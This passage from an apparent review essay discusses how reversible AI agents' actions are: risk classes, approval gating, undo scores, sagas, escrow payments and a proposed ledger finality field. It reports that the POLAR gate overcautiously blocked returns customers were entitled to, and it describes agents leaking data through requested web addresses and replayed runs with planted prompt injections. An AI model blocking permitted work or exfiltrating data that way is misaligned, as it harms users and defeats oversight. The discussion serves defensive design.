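| **R3**, hard to recover | Another person or an outside process has to help. | Change who can open a folder. | Ask every time. |
| **R4**, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it. | Email a private file to outsiders. | Never act without approval. |

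An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. The agent must already be able to write that state back without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit trail can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the second, since an agent that can read the old value may not have permission to write it back.

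The software looks up each tool's class in a registry, where rules can adjust the class according to the tool's inputs. It treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4, unless a server that the operator trusts describes the tool with standard hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". No combination of hints translates into R2, and the hints did not match the registry for 118 of the 481 tools that the researchers could compare.

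### What the registry and the replay showed

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, and its creators drafted the ratings with the help of AI. One creator then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, and 75 of those ratings matched the registry's. The review was not independent, because the reviewer approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had suggested them.

Where the reviewer and the registry disagreed, the reviewer's rating was higher in 67 cases and lower in six. The reviewer agreed with only one of the registry's 31 R1 ratings and raised the other 30. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking or having a budget, so if the reviewer is right, the registry gives agents too much freedom. Some of the disagreement is about whether to count everyone who might have noticed a change.

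The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see when the software would have requested approval. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in what the agent read. The researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the software would have paused every one of those actions. A simpler rule that requires approval before every write would have paused 18 of them.

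All 11 extra catches came from how the software treats web pages. Once the agent has read any data, the software treats opening an unapproved page as a possible leak, since the agent could hide the data in the address it requests. Without that assumption, the score fell back to 18. The replay is therefore decent evidence for monitoring what leaves the system, but weak evidence for the five levels.

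The classes also did not save users time. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, users would have received 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

### Undoing a change without erasing later work

Suppose an agent saves a copy of a report at 10:00 and then changes a figure in the first paragraph. At 10:20, a colleague adds a sentence to the second paragraph. At 11:00, the user notices that the agent's figure is wrong and asks the agent to undo the change. If the agent restores the saved copy, it removes both the wrong figure and the colleague's sentence.

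*Can You Undo It?* reports a test of this situation with four small text files and three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restore the saved copy** | Works | Erases the colleague's edit | Erases the colleague's edit |
| **Restore only if nobody has changed the file since** | Works | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
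| **Merge** | Works | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Stops and leaves the file alone |

The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify which change to remove. All four files gave the same results. The classification software does none of this, so an operator who relies on R1 has to supply a safe way to restore files. The researchers made the edits one at a time and did not test what happens if someone is typing during the restore.

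This kind of loss is easy to miss. In a database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have passed.

### Scoring the way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead of levels. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches for steps that would undo the change, using a list that a person has written for that line of business. A step that exactly reverses the change scores *w*, the list writer's confidence in it. A step that only makes up for the change scores

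*w* · (1 − *w*_loss)

where *w*_loss represents what the undo fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. If nothing can undo the change, or it has effects outside the system, the score is 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that is below 0.80.

For example, if *w* is 0.9 and *w*_loss is 0.1, a cancellable booking scores 0.81 and POLAR allows it. Ten such bookings in sequence also score 0.81, although the agent would have to pay ten fees to undo them. Kang and colleagues give an entry in an audit trail as another example of a loss. An undo that leaves a trace can therefore score lower than one that leaves none, but for a closed record it should score higher.

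POLAR was tested with six models that served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, including four of the six models on the airline tasks. The strongest model on the airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on them and from 0.38 to 0.17 at the shop. At the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which may be hard to undo but which a customer can have every right to request.

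Even the airline gains may have little to do with the score, because a rule that blocked every change might have worked as well. In a separate test, the researchers removed every way of undoing an airline change from the list, so POLAR blocked almost all changes. One model's average then rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

*Revisable by Design* divides actions into four classes: idempotent (such as reading a file), reversible, compensable and irreversible. It classes an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* classes deliberately sending something to outsiders as R4. Which class fits better depends on whether the correction arrives before anyone acts on the first email, and neither scheme can account for that by looking only at the tool. *Revisable by Design* gives a settled payment as an example of an irreversible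 action, but Citibank still had a legal claim to its money after the wires had settled, so that payment was closer to compensable.

Its main proposition covers cases where a user changes the instructions partway through a task and the new ones conflict with something the agent has already done. The work or expense of adapting depends on the class of that action. There is none for reading, usually little for a reversible action, and always some for a compensable one. After an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. A better planner or a more capable model can't improve on this. That takes different tools, or a workflow that leaves irreversible steps until later.

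This follows from the definitions and holds for actions the agent has already taken. But a planner often chooses the order of the steps, so better planning can reduce how often the agent has to undo anything.

### Sagas: planning the offsetting step in advance

Databases usually treat a group of related changes as all or nothing, and lock the records involved until the whole group is finished. If that takes hours, everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into steps that each take effect immediately. Each step *T*ᵢ comes with a compensating step *C*ᵢ. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

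*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or, if the job stops after step *j*,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

A compensating step offsets the effect of the original step, but does not necessarily return the database to its earlier state. Suppose an airline has sold 40 seats on a flight. A saga books one seat, then another customer books one, bringing the count to 42. If the saga fails, its compensating step should subtract one, leaving 41. Restoring the original count of 40 would leave out the other customer's seat.

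Some actions are harder to compensate for. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to explain a mistaken first one, and asking the bank to stop a cheque, but note that firing a missile may be impossible to undo. Other people can also see a saga before it finishes, so the airline might turn a customer away because the flight is full, then cancel a seat a minute later.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas for language-model agents. The software stores confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and the links between bookings outside the model, because a model can lose track of early details in a long session. The paper's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget.

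Suppose the agent books the flight to Berlin, a hotel there and the train to Cologne, then finds that Cologne has no rooms. It cancels the bookings in reverse order. With made-up prices, the traveller's account shows:

| Entry | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | $5,000 |
| Flight | −$900 | $4,100 |
| Berlin hotel | −$480 | $3,620 |
| Train | −$70 | $3,550 |
| Train refund, less $10 fee | +$60 | $3,610 |
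| Hotel refund | +$480 | $4,090 |
| Flight refund, less $150 fee | +$750 | $4,840 |

Each refund is a new transaction with its own date, and the original payments stay on the books. If the airline's refund never arrives, the traveller needs the original entry to show what the airline owes. An agent that deleted the three payments from an expense ledger and reset the balance to 5,000 dollars would hide 160 dollars of fees.

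The agent could have avoided those fees by checking that Cologne had rooms before it booked anything. Chang and Geng book flights first because the hotel dates depend on them, but an agent can usually check availability for every part of a trip without paying.

Running the compensating steps automatically isn't always right either. The traveller might prefer to spend six nights in Berlin and keep the flight. Permission to book a trip also doesn't clearly include permission to cancel it at a cost of 160 dollars, so the agent should ask first unless the traveller has agreed to this in advance.

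Chang and Geng's March 2025 experiments involved replanning a family dinner and a wedding after delays. They are some evidence that storing constraints outside the model helps it follow them, but they did not test whether the software could cancel real bookings.

### Paying later: escrow

When an airline cancels a ticket, it already has the traveller's money, so the traveller has to wait for a refund. A payment system can reduce this problem by holding the money until the seller delivers.

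Agents can already pay online sellers through x402, a protocol that usually moves stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency. The seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent signs a payment and repeats the request. In the fixed-price version, described in x402's *Exact*, the agent signs for only the advertised amount. Payments settle in about a second and can't be reversed once executed, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. To give a refund, the seller has to send a new transfer.

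That works well for a data request that costs a tenth of a cent, because a buyer who receives no data loses very little, but it works badly for a hotel room. Coinbase and Shopify therefore built the Commerce Payments Protocol, in which an escrow contract, a program on a blockchain, holds the money between buyer and seller. Shopify compares this to card payments, where the bank first sets the money aside and the merchant collects it later.

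*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) specifies how to coordinate such an escrow with the seller's booking system. An operator runs the process and passes messages between the buyer's agent, the seller and the escrow.

| Step | Who can take it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorise** | The operator, with the buyer's signature. | It moves from the buyer to the escrow. |
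| **Capture** | The operator, with a signed receipt for the seller's delivery or confirmation. | It moves from the escrow to the seller, less a fee. |
| **Void** | The operator, if the seller can't deliver. | All of it returns to the buyer. |
| **Reclaim** | The buyer, or anyone acting for the buyer, once the hold expires. | All of it returns to the buyer. |
| **Refund** | The operator, within the refund period. | The amount due under the seller's rules goes back to the buyer. |

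The seller might confirm a room just as the buyer takes the money back. To prevent this, the protocol sets three deadlines:

*t*_issue + *M* < *t*_h ≤ *t*_e − *δ*

Here *t*_e is when the hotel's hold on the room expires, *t*_h is when the buyer can first reclaim the money, and *t*_issue is the last moment at which the operator may tell the hotel to confirm. *M* allows time for the capture to go through, and *δ* allows for differences between clocks. Suppose the hotel holds the room until noon, *δ* is 30 seconds and *M* is four minutes. The buyer then becomes able to reclaim the money no later than 11:59:30, and the operator must tell the hotel to confirm before 11:55:30.

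During the hold, the buyer can't spend the money but gets it back unless the payment is captured in time. The hotel risks losing other sales by keeping a room off the market for a buyer who may not complete the purchase. If the hotel confirms in time but the operator's software fails and the capture arrives too late, the buyer can reclaim the money even though the hotel has sold the room. The protocol then requires the operator to pay the hotel. Because the hotel depends on the operator having enough money, the protocol limits how much the operator can promise.

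The buyer also has to trust the operator. The escrow stops the operator from sending the money to a stranger, but not from capturing it with a false receipt. For travel and shipped goods, the receipt proves only that the operator's software reported a confirmation from the seller's system. The buyer can challenge the receipt for a short period, such as 24 hours, and an arbiter can order a refund.

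Refunds are normally possible for at least 30 days after capture. When that period ends, the escrow blocks refunds, but the seller may still owe one under consumer law.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues have published a design but have not yet measured how it performs with real purchases. For instance, an operator's computers might fail for longer than *M* allows, and only a trial would show how often that happens.

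### The missing field

Under Reversibility Classes, an agent could be allowed to overwrite the wrong invoice without asking first. The registry rates a general database write R4, so by default the agent would have to ask. But an operator can lower the class by declaring that the software saves the old row before each change. The overwrite qualifies as R1 if the software does save the old row, the agent can restore it, and no outsider has yet seen the new figure. The agent may then make the change and tell the user afterwards. A correcting entry in an append-only ledger can be R2 at best, because nobody can remove it, so the agent has to ask.

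The third condition is about people who have seen the new figure, but the bank had relied on the old one. Impact measures based on reachability had a similar flaw, because they penalised the correction more than the overwrite.

*Can You Undo It?* warns that reversibility does not replace authorisation, and Kang and colleagues say that their score does not measure authorisation. An operator may still treat a low class as permission, and "act, then notify" encourages that. The Agentic Settlement Protocol handles authority more carefully, because its escrow records the stage each payment has reached and accepts each step only from certain parties and before certain deadlines.

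A ledger needs something similar, which one could call a finality field. For the invoice it might read:

```
status:       closed (posted 3 March by accounts)
may reopen:   financial controller
procedure:    correcting entry; keep the original readable
```

The software would check this field before it looked at the undo class:

| Proposed action | Undo class alone | With the finality field |
|---|---|---|
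| Edit a draft invoice after saving a copy | Act, then notify | Act, then notify |
| Overwrite a posted invoice after saving a copy | Act, then notify | Block, and suggest a correcting entry |
| Add a correcting entry with the controller's authority | Ask | Act, then notify |
| Add a correcting entry without that authority | Ask | Send a draft to the controller |

The agent can also use the field to find out whom to ask. Under R2, the software would prompt whoever is using the agent, who may be a bookkeeper with no more authority to correct the entry than the agent has.

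The field has to belong to the record, because the same tool can write to both draft and posted invoices. The registry can take a tool's inputs into account, but an invoice number doesn't show whether the invoice is posted. The software has to look that up, and the answer can change a moment later if the month closes.

The database can prevent this by checking the status and making the change in a single command, such as "set the amount to 100 if this invoice is still a draft". If someone has posted the invoice, the command changes nothing. *Can You Undo It?* used the same technique to undo database edits. Its command restored an old value only if the row still held what the agent had written, so it did not overwrite a colleague's later change.

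If the field is empty, the agent should treat the status as unknown and ask, just as the registry treats an unknown tool as R4. Old files will often lack the field, and so will a budget that became final only because people began to copy figures from it. To avoid asking every week, the agent could ask the budget's owner once and record the answer in the field, with the owner's name and the date.
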